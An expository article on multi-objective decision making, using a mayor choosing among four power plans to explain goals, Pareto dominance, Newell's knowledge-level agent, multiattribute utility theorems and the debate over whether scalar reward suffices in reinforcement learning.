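# Judging outcomes by several criteria: multi-objective decision making in goal-directed agents and their coalitions

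## What it means to judge an outcome by one goal or by several criteria

Multi-objective decision making is the part of decision theory that studies choices in which someone compares possible outcomes by several criteria. For example, a patient choosing a treatment cares about survival, side effects and cost. Work in artificial intelligence has often started instead with an agent (a person, firm or program that chooses actions) that has goals, each of which an outcome either meets or fails to meet. Knowing which description fits an agent helps predict what it will choose. It also helps predict whom the agent will work with, because a coalition (a group of agents that agree to act together for mutual gain) may serve one of a member's objectives and harm another.

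### Outcomes, goals and preferences

An outcome is a state of affairs that an action may bring about. A criterion is one respect in which an agent compares outcomes, such as air quality. An objective adds the direction the agent prefers, such as cleaner air. A goal adds a satisfaction condition, a test that every outcome either passes or fails, such as whether the air is clean enough to meet the legal limit. Writers use these terms loosely, and Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) note in *Generating Objectives* that "criteria", "goals" and "value attributes" all sometimes stand for what they call objectives. The difference between an objective and a goal is still useful because a better score on an objective is always possible, even after a goal has been met.

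Let $X$ be the set of outcomes. A goal is a function $g$ that gives each outcome in $X$ the value 1 (satisfied) or 0 (not satisfied). It does not measure by how much an outcome passes or fails.

A preference order can carry more information than a single goal. It is a relation $x \succsim y$, read "$x$ is at least as good as $y$". Textbooks usually require it to be transitive (if $x$ is at least as good as $y$, and $y$ as $z$, then $x$ is at least as good as $z$) and complete (for any two outcomes, at least one is at least as good as the other). A utility function $u$ represents such an order if $u(x) \geq u(y)$ exactly when $x \succsim y$. Only the ranking matters, so doubling every value of $u$ leaves the order it represents unchanged. A single goal $g$ is a limiting case. If the agent cares about nothing else, $g$ is itself a utility function with two values, and the order it represents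 has two tiers, with all outcomes in the same tier tied.

With several criteria, each outcome instead gets a list of scores, called a vector payoff. Raiffa (1969), in *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives*, used this setup for transport planning in the Northeast Corridor of the United States and for medical treatment. He described each alternative by a sequence of numbers, where the $i$th number is its score on the $i$th attribute. We can write the scores of outcome $x$ as $v(x) = (v_1(x), \dots, v_n(x))$, with each scale arranged so that higher is better. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one.

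To apply dominance, an agent only needs to know which direction is better on each scale, not how much of one thing it would give up for another. Because it uses so little information, dominance often doesn't settle which option to choose.

### A mayor and four power plans

The standard book on such choices is *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1976). Keeney and Raiffa describe their approach as prescriptive and write for ordinarily intelligent people who want to think hard about a real problem. They do not claim that people actually choose this way, since most people do not think systematically about hard choices, nor do they offer an ideal for a being of unlimited intellect.

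One of the book's opening cases is a mayor who must weigh a new power station against residents' health and the city's economy. In *A Rational Approach to Governmental Decision Concerning Air Pollution*, Ellis and Keeney studied a similar choice faced by real officials, the legal limit on sulphur in the fuels that New York City burns. They identified seven major objectives from a city administrator's point of view, including effects on physical and on psychological health. The costs and benefits fell on different people, businesses and organisations, and some effects reached far into the future.

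A much smaller version is enough to show how the definitions work. Suppose the mayor has four plans and scores each from 0 to 10 for clean air and for power supply. (The plans and scores are this reference's own illustration and describe no real city.)

| Plan | Clean air | Power supply | Supply at least 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 9 | 2 | fails |
| Coal | 2 | 9 | passes |
| Mixed | 5 | 5 | passes |
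| Small mixed | 4 | 4 | passes |

Suppose first that a mayor has a single goal, a supply score of at least 4. This goal separates wind from the other three plans, which may matter a great deal if the lights go out below 4, but it treats those three as equal. Coal ties with the small mixed plan, despite having more than twice its supply and half its clean air. The larger mixed plan also ties with the small one, although it is better on both criteria and no one who cares about air and supply would have a reason, on these scores, to choose the smaller plan.

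A mayor who wants the mixed plan can write a goal that only it meets, by requiring a score of at least 5 on both criteria. But if the site for the mixed plan becomes unavailable, the remaining three plans all fail, and the goal gives the mayor no basis for choosing among them. No other condition avoids ties, because each of the $2^4 = 16$ ways to sort four plans into passes and failures puts at least two plans in the same class. The verdict "fails" also doesn't show that wind and coal fail for opposite reasons, which a mayor looking for a compromise would most want to know.

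The mixed plan dominates the small mixed plan because it scores 5 against 4 on each criterion. Dominance doesn't settle any of the other five pairs, because in each pair one plan is better on air and the other is better on supply. Wind, for example, beats coal on air but loses on supply. Keeney and Raiffa treat this as the normal situation, in which dominance may remove some alternatives but often no alternative is better than all the others on every objective.

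A mayor who goes by dominance alone has incomplete preferences, because there are some pairs of plans she neither ranks nor judges equal. Unranked plans can't all count as equally good. If the small mixed plan were exactly as good as wind, and wind exactly as good as the mixed plan, then the small mixed plan would be exactly as good as the mixed plan, but it is plainly worse. She can drop the small mixed plan only because the mixed plan is available. If the mixed plan disappears, she has to consider the small one again, along with wind and coal.

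To go further, the mayor has to decide how much clean air a point of supply is worth. Keeney and Raiffa call this a value tradeoff and describe it as "vexing". They quote an associate who held that the purpose of the analysis is "to get your head straightened out", which assumes that careful questioning can turn what is already in the mayor's head into a ranking. Allen Newell, who approached the problem through goals, doubted that this is always true.

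### Newell's agent and its conflicting goals

Newell (1980), *The Knowledge Level*, gives an unusually explicit account of what it is to be a goal-directed agent. Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie-Mellon University, delivered it as his address as first president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Engineers already describe the same computer at several levels: voltages in circuits, bits in logic, symbols in programs. Newell proposed a level above the program, at which an observer describes a system only by what it knows, what it wants and what it can do, and leaves out how it computes. People make knowledge-level predictions about each other all the time, such as when someone expects a friend at a restaurant because she knows where it is and said she would come.

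An agent at this level has a body that can carry out actions, knowledge, and a set of goals. A goal is knowledge of a state of affairs that the agent strives to realise. One law governs the agent's behaviour, the principle of rationality: if the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Selecting an action means adding it to a set of candidates, from which the agent's final action must come. The principle links knowledge and goals to actions but does not define a best action.

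Newell added auxiliary principles because the law often leaves several candidate actions. If two actions both lead to a goal, the agent selects both, because they are equally acceptable for reaching it. If the actions that lead to one goal form the set $A_1$ and those that lead to another form $A_2$, the agent keeps the intersection $A_1 \cap A_2$, since achieving both goals is better than achieving only one. He called this the preference for joint goal satisfaction.

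Suppose the mayor has two goals, a score of at least 4 for supply and a score of at least 4 for clean air. The coal, mixed and small mixed plans meet the supply goal, and the wind, mixed and small mixed plans meet the clean air goal. Only the two mixed plans meet both, so joint satisfaction rules out coal, which the supply goal alone could not do. It does not decide between the two mixed plans. Newell suggested that in such cases general goals, like keeping cost or effort low, will often pick one action out of an otherwise equal set. If the small mixed plan is cheaper, a cost goal could select it and exclude the mixed plan, even though the mixed plan dominates it on supply and clean air. That would not be a mistake, because dominance is relative to a list of criteria, and the list now includes cost.

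If both conditions are raised to 6, supply selects only coal, clean air selects only wind, and the intersection is empty. Newell anticipated this problem and extended the notion of a goal again, to include preferences for one state of affairs over another that do not depend on how well each serves a common higher goal. A mayor who puts supply before clean air, for example, would choose coal. For uncertain results, Newell pointed to further extensions from decision theory, such as expected values or minimising the largest possible loss. He denied that such extensions would ever produce a principle that always determines the action.

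His illustration is Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?". A king has caught his daughter's lover and makes him open one of two identical doors in a public arena. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a lady he will marry, who is the princess's chief rival in beauty. The princess has found out which door is which and signals one to her lover, who opens it without hesitation. Stockton stops there and asks the reader whether the lady or the tiger was behind it.

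The story is useful because it isolates a conflict between goals. The princess has the knowledge she needs, and her signal will certainly work. She wants her lover to live and she wants him not to marry her rival, but each signal she can give defeats one of these goals. An observer who knew everything she knows and wants would still be unable to compute her choice. Newell concluded that several goals need not be compatible, and that there need not be a higher principle to resolve the conflict. The princess did resolve it somehow, but a description of her knowledge and goals may not cover how she did so. Newell thought whole ranges of behaviour might be describable only one level down, in terms of the processing itself.

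A decision theorist would say that the princess preferred the outcome she chose, so a utility function that gives that outcome the higher number describes her. Newell acknowledged in a footnote that one can always posit a complete set of preferences that fixes every selection. But such a theory assumes the selections instead of deriving actions from goals and knowledge of the task, which in his view "abandons the enterprise".

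This answer seems right against a utility function that the observer infers from the choice after the event, because nobody could have used that function to predict which door it would be. The answer has less force where the preferences come from somewhere other than the choice they are meant to explain. Keeney and Raiffa's mayor, for example, can answer questions about small tradeoffs first and then use the answers to derive a decision about the power station. The story cannot settle whether every agent has such answers to give, since its author withheld the ending. It does show that an agent's set of goals, even together with complete knowledge, need not determine what the agent does.

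### Several goals, each with its own condition

Luigi Sauro, a computer scientist who has modelled coalitions among goal-directed agents, gives an agent several judgement criteria and pairs each objective with its own satisfaction condition. He does this because many choices, like the mayor's, depend on several things at once, and a single condition cannot express how they conflict.

Combining requirements into one goal can hide differences that separate goals would show. Suppose the mayor wants a plan to score at least 4 on each criterion. If she uses one goal, "clean air at least 4 and supply at least 4", wind and coal both fail and look the same. If she uses two goals, each plan gets two results, clean air first, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Wind gets (1, 0), coal gets (0, 1), and both mixed plans get (1, 1). The test is no stricter than before, but the mayor can now see which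 requirement a failing plan misses.

Knowing which condition a plan fails can help an agent choose partners. A mayor who knows that wind fails only on supply can look for a partner with power to spare, perhaps a neighbouring city. With the fused goal, she would know only that the wind plan is not good enough. Separate conditions also let two agents share an objective but differ about when it is met. One city may accept a supply of 4 while another needs 6. Whether a joint plan is acceptable to both can depend on that difference, which Sauro's rules for coalitions can then take into account.

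Such an agent is still far from having a full preference order. Two goals sort outcomes into at most four classes, and $n$ goals into at most $2^n$. All outcomes in a class tie, however different their scores, so the small mixed plan still ties with the plan that dominates it.

### Two different simplifications

An agent with full score lists can therefore make its task easier in two ways. It can reduce each scale to pass or fail and keep every criterion, as in the pairs of ones and zeros above, or it can drop some criteria and keep the full scale for the rest. An agent with one goal on one criterion combines both simplifications.

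| Plan | Full scores (air, supply) | Each scale cut at 4 | Supply score only | One goal: supply at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | (9, 2) | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Coal | (2, 9) | (0, 1) | 9 | 1 |
| Mixed | (5, 5) | (1, 1) | 5 | 1 |
| Small mixed | (4, 4) | (1, 1) | 4 | 1 |

The two middle columns lose different information. Cutting both scales at 4 leaves wind and coal unranked, so the conflict between air and supply still shows, but the mixed plan's advantage over the small one doesn't. Using supply as the only criterion preserves that advantage but hides the conflict, and it puts the four plans in a complete order with coal on top.

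Neither simplification can reverse a dominance relation. If one plan is at least as good as another on every criterion, it passes every test that the other passes, and it is still at least as good on whichever criteria remain. But both simplifications can rank plans that were unranked before. On the full scores, the small mixed plan was unranked against wind and coal. With the scales cut at 4, it dominates both. With the cuts at 5, it scores (0, 0) and both dominate it. So the rankings depend on which criteria an agent drops, and depend heavily on where it cuts its scales.

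Coarsening every scale to pass or fail and keeping only one criterion also differ in how many possible score lists they leave. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, two criteria allow 121 lists. Coarsening reduces this to 4, and keeping one criterion reduces it to 11. Ten criteria allow $11^{10}$ lists, about 26 billion, which coarsening reduces to 1,024 and keeping one criterion reduces to 11. An agent that coarsens can use rough measurements, since it only needs to know whether each score passes, but it may have to check all ten criteria. An agent that keeps one criterion can ignore the other nine but has to measure that one well.

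Familiar decision rules differ in whether they coarsen the scales or reduce the number of criteria used. In satisficing, a model from the economist Herbert Simon, an agent searches until an option meets its aspiration levels and then stops. This coarsens each scale to acceptable or unacceptable. An agent following a lexicographic rule compares options on the most important criterion and looks at the next only to break ties, so it keeps the full scales but often uses only one criterion. If people in an experiment chose a flat by rent and never looked at its size, that would be evidence that they use fewer criteria, but it would not show that they divide rents into acceptable and unacceptable.

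## Theorems on reducing several criteria to one number

An agent loses information when it reduces its scales to pass or fail, or ignores some of its criteria. Scalarisation, which turns a list of scores into one number, can keep every criterion and use each full scale. Once the mayor has settled her tradeoff between clean air and supply, she can rank all four plans. Several theorems give the conditions an agent's preferences must meet for one number to represent them. The oldest is about choices under risk and doesn't mention criteria.

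### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that chooses between lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome, such as an even chance of the wind plan and the coal plan. Their theorem, which Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) restate in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, rests on four axioms:

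- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, as well as any two sure outcomes.
- Transitivity: the rule already given for outcomes also holds for lotteries.
- Independence: mixing lotteries A and B with the same third lottery C, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers. A mayor who prefers wind to coal also prefers a coin toss between wind and the small mixed plan to a coin toss between coal and the small mixed plan.
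- Continuity: if the agent ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, $\sum_x p(x)\,u(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$. The only changes to $u$ that preserve all the agent's preferences are adding a constant and multiplying by a positive constant. Squaring positive utilities, for example, keeps the order of sure outcomes but can reverse the order of lotteries.

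An agent that satisfies the axioms can still care about many criteria, because the theorem places no restriction on what an outcome is. An outcome can be a list of any number of scores. A mayor who cares only about supply can satisfy the axioms, and so can a mayor who cares about supply, air, cost and her own re-election. Each acts as if she maximised one expected utility, because her choices between gambles are consistent with one another. Someone who knew only that she maximised expected utility could not tell how many criteria she had.

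The theorem also gives no practical way to find $u$. The mayor would have to answer a separate question about almost every one of the 121 possible score lists. With ten criteria, there would be billions of questions.

### Keeney and Raiffa's conditions and the mayor's utility function

Keeney and Raiffa's method cuts the number of questions by first checking whether the agent's preferences have a simple structure. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) sets out two conditions.

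Preferential independence is about tradeoffs between sure outcomes. A pair of criteria is preferentially independent of the others if the agent's tradeoffs between the two do not depend on the levels of the rest. Suppose the mayor adds cost as a third criterion, and clean air and supply are preferentially independent of it. If she would give up two points of clean air for one point of supply in a cheap plan, she would do the same in an expensive one.

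One criterion is utility independent of the others if the agent's preferences between gambles on that criterion alone do not depend on the levels at which the other scores are fixed. For example, if an air score of 5 is as good as a coin toss between 0 and 10 when supply is 2, the two are also equally good when supply is 9.

For three or more criteria, Keeney's theorem needs one criterion that is utility independent of all the rest and forms a preferentially independent pair with each of them. For two criteria, it is enough that each is utility independent of the other. The utility function must then have one of two forms, additive or multiplicative:

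$$u(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n k_i\,u_i(x_i) \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1 + k\,u(x) = \prod_{i=1}^n \bigl(1 + k\,k_i\,u_i(x_i)\bigr).$$

Here $u_i$ is a utility function for criterion $i$ alone, running from 0 at the worst score to 1 at the best. The $k_i$ are scaling constants between 0 and 1. If they add up to 1, the additive form holds. Otherwise the multiplicative form holds, and the extra constant $k$ follows from $1 + k = \prod (1 + k\,k_i)$.

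A further condition, additive independence, implies the additive form. It requires that the agent care only about the chances of each score on each criterion, not about which scores occur together. To test it, an analyst can offer a choice between two coin tosses. The first gives either the best score on both air and supply or the worst score on both. The second gives either the best air with the worst supply or the worst air with the best supply. Both tosses offer an even chance of the best and the worst on each criterion, so an agent who satisfies additive independence is indifferent between them. A mayor who prefers the first toss values clean air more when the city has power.

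Next the analyst elicits the numbers. Suppose the mayor finds an air score of 5 as good as a coin toss between 0 and 10, gives matching answers for other air scores, and answers the same way about supply. Her utility for each criterion alone is then just the score divided by 10, which we can call $a$ for air and $s$ for supply. To find the scaling constant for air, the analyst asks her to compare a plan that certainly scores 10 on air and 0 on supply with a gamble that gives 10 on both with probability $p$ and 0 on both otherwise. At what $p$ are they equally good? The gamble has expected utility $p$, so her answer is the utility of the sure plan, which is the scaling constant. If she answers 0.2, and answers 0.2 again with air and supply swapped, the constants add up to 0.4 and her utility is multiplicative. Solving $1 + k = (1 + 0.2k)^2$ gives $k = 15$, and her utility function is

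$$U = 0.2a + 0.2s + 0.6as.$$

A low answer like 0.2 means that clean air without power is not much better to her than having neither. The constant depends on the range of the scale, so it does not measure how important air is in general. If every possible plan scored between 4 and 6 on air, the constant for air would be smaller.

| Plan | $a$ | $s$ | $0.2a + 0.2s$ | $0.6as$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
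| Wind | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.220 | 0.108 | 0.328 |
| Coal | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.220 | 0.108 | 0.328 |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.350 |
| Small mixed | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.096 | 0.256 |

The mixed plan wins because of the product term, but its lead is narrow and depends on her answers. If she had answered 0.3 instead of 0.2 to both questions, her utility function would be $0.3a + 0.3s + 0.4as$, and wind and coal would beat the mixed plan by 0.402 to 0.400. The switch happens at an answer of about 0.29. Few people can confidently tell a 20 per cent chance from a 30 per cent chance by introspection, so Keeney's procedure ends by varying the parameters to see whether the recommendation changes.

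### Why no weighted sum selects the mixed plan

A simpler way to combine the scores is to give each criterion a weight and add the weighted scores. With weight $w$ on air and $1 - w$ on supply, wind scores $2 + 7w$, coal scores $9 - 7w$ and the mixed plan scores 5 whatever the weight. Wind beats the mixed plan when $w$ is above 3/7, and coal beats it when $w$ is below 4/7. Every weight meets at least one of these conditions, so the mixed plan never comes first, even though no other plan dominates it.

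A plot of the plans, with air on one axis and supply on the other, shows why. The straight line between wind at (9, 2) and coal at (2, 9) has its midpoint at (5.5, 5.5), above and to the right of the mixed plan at (5, 5). For any weights, the midpoint's score is the average of wind's and coal's scores, so one of them scores at least as high as the midpoint, which scores higher than the mixed plan. The undominated plans form the Pareto front, and the mixed plan lies in a dent in that front. Outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and as that line moves in from the top right, it reaches at least one end of the front before the dent. The curves along which $U$ is constant bend towards the origin, so one of them can reach the mixed plan before either end.

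The limit applies only to sums of the raw scores. The multiplicative form for $U$ can be written $1 + 15U = (1 + 3a)(1 + 3s)$, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. A mayor who adds $\log(1 + 3a)$ and $\log(1 + 3s)$ ranks all sure plans exactly as $U$ does, with the mixed plan on top. But she can't use the expected value of this sum to rank gambles, because it would make her indifferent in the coin-toss test for additive independence. Under $U$, the toss between all and nothing has an expected utility of 0.5, while the other toss has only 0.2.

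Keeney describes a study in which Roche examined how a small school district divided money among four junior-high programmes. Roche checked with nine officials that each pair of criteria was preferentially independent of the others. This justified an additive function when results were certain, but not necessarily under uncertainty.

### What a pass-or-fail utility discards

A goal, with value 1 for outcomes that satisfy it and 0 for the rest, can also serve as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. The expected utility of a lottery is then the probability of satisfying the goal. An agent that maximises this probability obeys all four axioms, so its preferences are coherent, but its utility function does not represent how much better one outcome is than another.

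Only the mixed plan meets the goal of scoring at least 5 on both criteria. A pass-or-fail utility therefore gives both wind and the small mixed plan 0, although $U$ gives them 0.328 and 0.256. Because the agent cares only about the chance of a pass, it would give up the wind plan for a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of the mixed plan and a 99 per cent chance of the small mixed plan. By $U$ that gamble is worth about 0.257, well below wind. The agent will also accept any risk among failing outcomes without compensation, and it will give up nothing to improve an outcome that already passes. How much the agent loses by $U$ depends on the available plans. When every plan either passes comfortably or fails badly, a pass-or-fail utility and the full $U$ will often agree.

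### The Mexico City airport study

In 1971 Mexico's Ministry of Public Works had to recommend to the President how to develop the capital's airports for the rest of the century. De Neufville, Raiffa and Keeney worked with the ministry on a decision analysis. In *A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives*, Keeney (1973) compared strategies by six criteria: cost, safety, capacity, noise, social disruption and access time. The strategies differed in which aircraft (domestic, international or military) would use which airport. The analysts elicited a utility function over the six criteria from Mexico's Director of Airports.

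A second model, of how the government should proceed, added criteria that are harder to measure, such as political effects, prestige and the flexibility to change course later. According to Keeney, who was one of the analysts, the work had a major effect on what the ministry recommended, but its effect on the final decision was unclear. The study does show that an official could answer enough questions to produce a utility function over six conflicting criteria.

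An agent may be able to produce such a function without following it. Yntema and Klem tested this with twenty US Air Force pilots, in a study that Keeney summarises. They elicited each pilot's utility function for the safety of a landing, based on cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. They then showed each pilot forty pairs of situations, compared his choices with those his utility function implied, and found the match satisfactory. This is the kind of evidence needed to answer Newell's objection, since the functions were elicited before the pilots made their choices.

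Keeney also used the method when no decision was pending. In *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975), he assessed a utility function with ten criteria for members of the consulting firm Woodward-Clyde. He thought one use of such an exercise was to find out where people in a group actually disagree.

### The dispute over scalar reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number that it receives after each action. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the reward hypothesis: maximising the expected sum of such a number can express everything we mean by goals and purposes. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is Enough* (2021) and argued that reward maximisation is enough to account for intelligence and its associated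 abilities. They knew that agents can have several objectives, but held that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives". (A scalar is a single number.)

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) objected that a linear weighting limits which solutions an agent can find, because the dent in the Pareto front keeps the mixed plan from winning. They added that no single number can represent some rankings, such as one in which the smallest gain in safety outweighs any gain in speed. They also argued that an agent which learns about each reward separately can adapt at once when its priorities change, while an agent that has only seen the total has to learn again. They rejected the claim that scalar reward is the general case and several rewards a special one, since a single reward is a list of length one and methods for lists also cover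 it.

The point about weighted sums is correct, but it doesn't show that scalar rewards are too weak, because a scalar reward need not be a weighted sum. Choosing by $U$, which is a single number, gives the mixed plan. The point about adapting to new priorities still holds, because an agent that only ever observed $U$ could not recover the air and supply scores behind it from its experience.

Vamplew and colleagues also argued from biology that one signal could not aggregate both pain, which calls for an immediate response, and hunger, which can wait for hours or days. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) also criticize the reward hypothesis, but they reject this inference. A fixed function can combine several drives into one number, and if the right weights depend on circumstances, the description of the agent's state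 can include those circumstances. For example, an animal's reward for eating can depend on how hungry and how badly hurt it is.

### Which preferences a step-by-step reward can express

The mayor chooses once, so her reward could be the utility of the plan she picks. Reinforcement learning programs act many times and collect reward at each step, and the right reward for an action can then depend on earlier actions. Suppose a city builds its power system in stages, and one stage raises $s$ by 0.1. That stage raises $U$ by 0.02 if earlier stages left the air score $a$ at 0, and by 0.074 if they left it at 0.9.

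A reward is Markov if it depends only on the agent's current state and action. The standard model of the environment, a Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions and a probability for each next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) identifies exactly which preferences scalar rewards can express. It defines a goal as a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories of observations and actions. If those preferences obey the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, they can always be expressed by a scalar reward equal to the rise in utility at each step. This reward generally depends on the whole history, which a limited agent may not be able to store. For a Markov reward, the preferences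 must also obey a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Under this axiom, putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their values by a factor $\gamma(t)$ that depends only on that step. The five axioms are necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward, provided that the discount may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues therefore neither affirm nor reject the reward hypothesis.

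They also show how a goal with a constraint can break the axioms. Suppose the mayor wants as much expected supply as possible, so long as the expected air score is at least 5, and ranks every lottery that meets this limit above every lottery that doesn't. She prefers the mixed plan to coal, which fails the limit. Now combine each of them with an even chance of wind. Coal and wind average 5.5 on air and 5.5 on supply, while the mixed plan and wind average 7 and 3.5. Both gambles meet the limit, so she now prefers the one with coal for its higher expected supply, which violates independence. Her preferences also violate continuity. She ranks the mixed plan above wind and wind above coal, but replacing even a tiny chance of the mixed plan with coal lowers the expected air score below 5 and makes the gamble worse than wind.

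Hamidi and Deacon base their argument on goals of this kind. An animal has to keep certain variables within limits, so they describe its drives as minimum requirements rather than quantities to maximise. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death below a limit. The only optimal policy for such a goal may be random, whereas a scalar reward always has at least one optimal policy that is not. In the mayor's case, the best lottery is coal with probability 4/7 and wind with probability 3/7. It averages 5 on air and 6 on supply, so it beats the mixed plan.

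That recommendation is hard to accept for a power system that the city builds once. Residents will breathe the air from whichever plan is chosen, and in four cases out of seven that plan will be coal. Limits on averages make more sense when the choice repeats often enough for good and bad results to offset each other, or when the limit is itself on a probability, as with the animal's risk budget. For safety requirements, Shakerinava and colleagues instead keep independence and drop only continuity, which leads to rewards that the agent compares in order of priority.

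### Tasks that have no scalar Markov reward

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found simple tasks that no scalar Markov reward can express. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, examined one of them, in which an agent moves between two states and can take action 1 or action 2 in each. Its designer accepts the two policies that take different actions in the two states and rejects the two that take the same action in both. A scalar Markov reward would have to make both accepted policies optimal. But in each state, one accepted policy takes action 1 and the other takes action 2, so both actions would be optimal there. Every combination of actions would then be optimal, including the two that the designer rejects.

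Miura solves the task with two rewards and a minimum total for each. Action 1 earns (0, 0), action 2 earns (1, −1), and later rewards shrink by a factor of 0.9 per step. A policy is acceptable if its totals are at least 2 and −8. Always taking action 2 gives 10 and −10, which fails the second minimum, and never taking it gives 0 and 0, which fails the first. Accepted policies have a first total between 2 and 8. In effect, the agent has two goals with separate satisfaction conditions, one for taking action 2 enough and one for not taking it too much.

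Miura also proved when this works in general. Each policy corresponds to a point that gives the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. A list of rewards with minimums can separate the accepted policies from the rejected ones if and only if no rejected point is a weighted average of accepted points. A single reward with a minimum requires the stricter condition that no weighted average of accepted points is also a weighted average of rejected points.

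The two-state task shows that a Markov reward cannot make the value of an action depend on what the agent does elsewhere. It doesn't show that agents with several criteria need several numbers, since it involves no conflicting criteria. Abel and colleagues attribute their negative results to the Markov restriction, and Bowling and colleagues show that this task violates only the fifth of their axioms. If the agent alternates between the states and remembers its last action, a scalar reward for doing something different from last time would express the task.

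In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider an agent that receives several rewards and whose objective ranks policies using the expected discounted total of each. They ask whether a single Markov reward, in the same environment and with the same discount factor, would rank all policies in the same order. They prove that if such a reward exists, some weighted sum of the original rewards also works. The converse is simple, since learning with a fixed weighted sum of rewards is ordinary reinforcement learning, as *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes. Objectives that aren't equivalent to a weighted sum therefore can't be expressed as a single Markov reward. Skalse and Abate show that, except in trivial cases, this rules out four objectives: ranking rewards by priority, maximising the lowest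 total, maximising the number of totals that reach a threshold, and maximising one total subject to a minimum on another.

The proof requires the reward to reproduce the full ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate also show that a scalar Markov reward can make any single policy optimal, as long as the policy is deterministic and doesn't change over time. They require the full ranking because learning programs in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly. This is a good reason for an engineer designing a reward, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether one number could account for a particular agent's behavior.

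These objectives work on expected totals, which also matters. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) distinguishes a policy's return, a list of totals that varies with chance, from its value, the expected list. An agent with $U$ could average the scores and then apply $U$, or apply $U$ to each outcome and then average. For a coin toss between wind and coal, averaging first gives (5.5, 5.5) and a utility of about 0.40, which beats the mixed plan, while applying $U$ first gives 0.328, which does not. Only an agent that applies $U$ first obeys the independence axiom, which requires that a toss between equally good plans, such as wind and coal, be no better than either.

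Skalse and Abate's result is consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, because ranking rewards by priority violates continuity and the other three objectives can all violate independence. Maximising the lowest total, for example, ranks the toss between wind and coal above both plans.

The Markov restriction can still rule out preferences that obey all four axioms. Skalse and Abate prove that if $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, two Markov rewards rank all histories the same way only if one's totals are the other's, rescaled and shifted. A cautious agent, for whom each extra unit of the total is worth less than the one before, therefore has a utility function but no Markov reward that matches it in every environment. A match is possible in some environments, such as those where the agent's path branches like a tree and never returns to an earlier state, because each state then records the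 agent's history.

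## Theorems on agents whose criteria cannot be reduced to one number

An agent that violates any of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms has no utility function whose expected value it always maximises. If it violates only continuity, it instead has several utility functions, ranked by priority. If it violates only completeness, it has several utility functions and prefers one option to another only when they all agree.

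### Lexicographic preferences

Suppose the mayor puts clean air first and looks at supply only to break ties. This lexicographic rule ranks the plans in the order wind, mixed, small mixed, coal. As long as scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, one number can represent the rule. She can multiply the air score by 11 and add the supply score. Each point of air then adds 11, while supply adds at most 10. Wind gets 101, the mixed plan 60, the small mixed plan 48 and coal 31.

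This stops working if scores can take any value between 0 and 10. The economist Gérard Debreu gave this ordering in 1954 as an example of preferences that are complete and transitive but have no utility function. Suppose that such a function $u$ existed. For each air score $a$, a supply of 10 is better than a supply of 0, so there is a gap between $u(a, 0)$ and $u(a, 10)$. If $b$ is a higher air score than $a$, then $(b, 0)$ is better than $(a, 10)$, so the whole gap for $b$ lies above the gap for $a$, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains at least one fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), so every real number between 0 and 10 would have a fraction of its own. That is impossible, because one can list all the fractions in a sequence but not all the real numbers between 0 and 10.

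No instrument measures air quality to infinitely many decimals, so Debreu's example does not affect a real mayor who chooses between sure plans. Gambles are a more practical problem. Suppose she ranks gambles by their expected air score and uses expected supply to break ties. A builder offers an improved mixed plan that scores 5 on air and 9 on supply. She prefers it to the mixed plan, and she prefers the mixed plan to the small one. Continuity requires some gamble between the improved plan and the small one to be exactly as good as the mixed plan, but no such gamble exists. Even a one-in-a-million chance of the small plan brings the expected air score below 5, so she rejects the gamble, and with no such chance she prefers the improved plan. Under the formula that multiplies air by 11, she would accept any chance of the small plan below one in four, so the formula describes her choices between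 sure plans but not between gambles.

In *Multidimensional Utilities*, Hausner (1954) showed that an agent that keeps the other three axioms but drops continuity has a list of utility functions in order of priority. It compares options by the expected value of the first function, uses the second only to break exact ties, and so on. The list is finite if there are finitely many outcomes. Each function need not match a single criterion. For example, a mayor could put the multiplicative function $U$ first and use the number of local jobs to choose between wind and coal, which $U$ ranks as equal.

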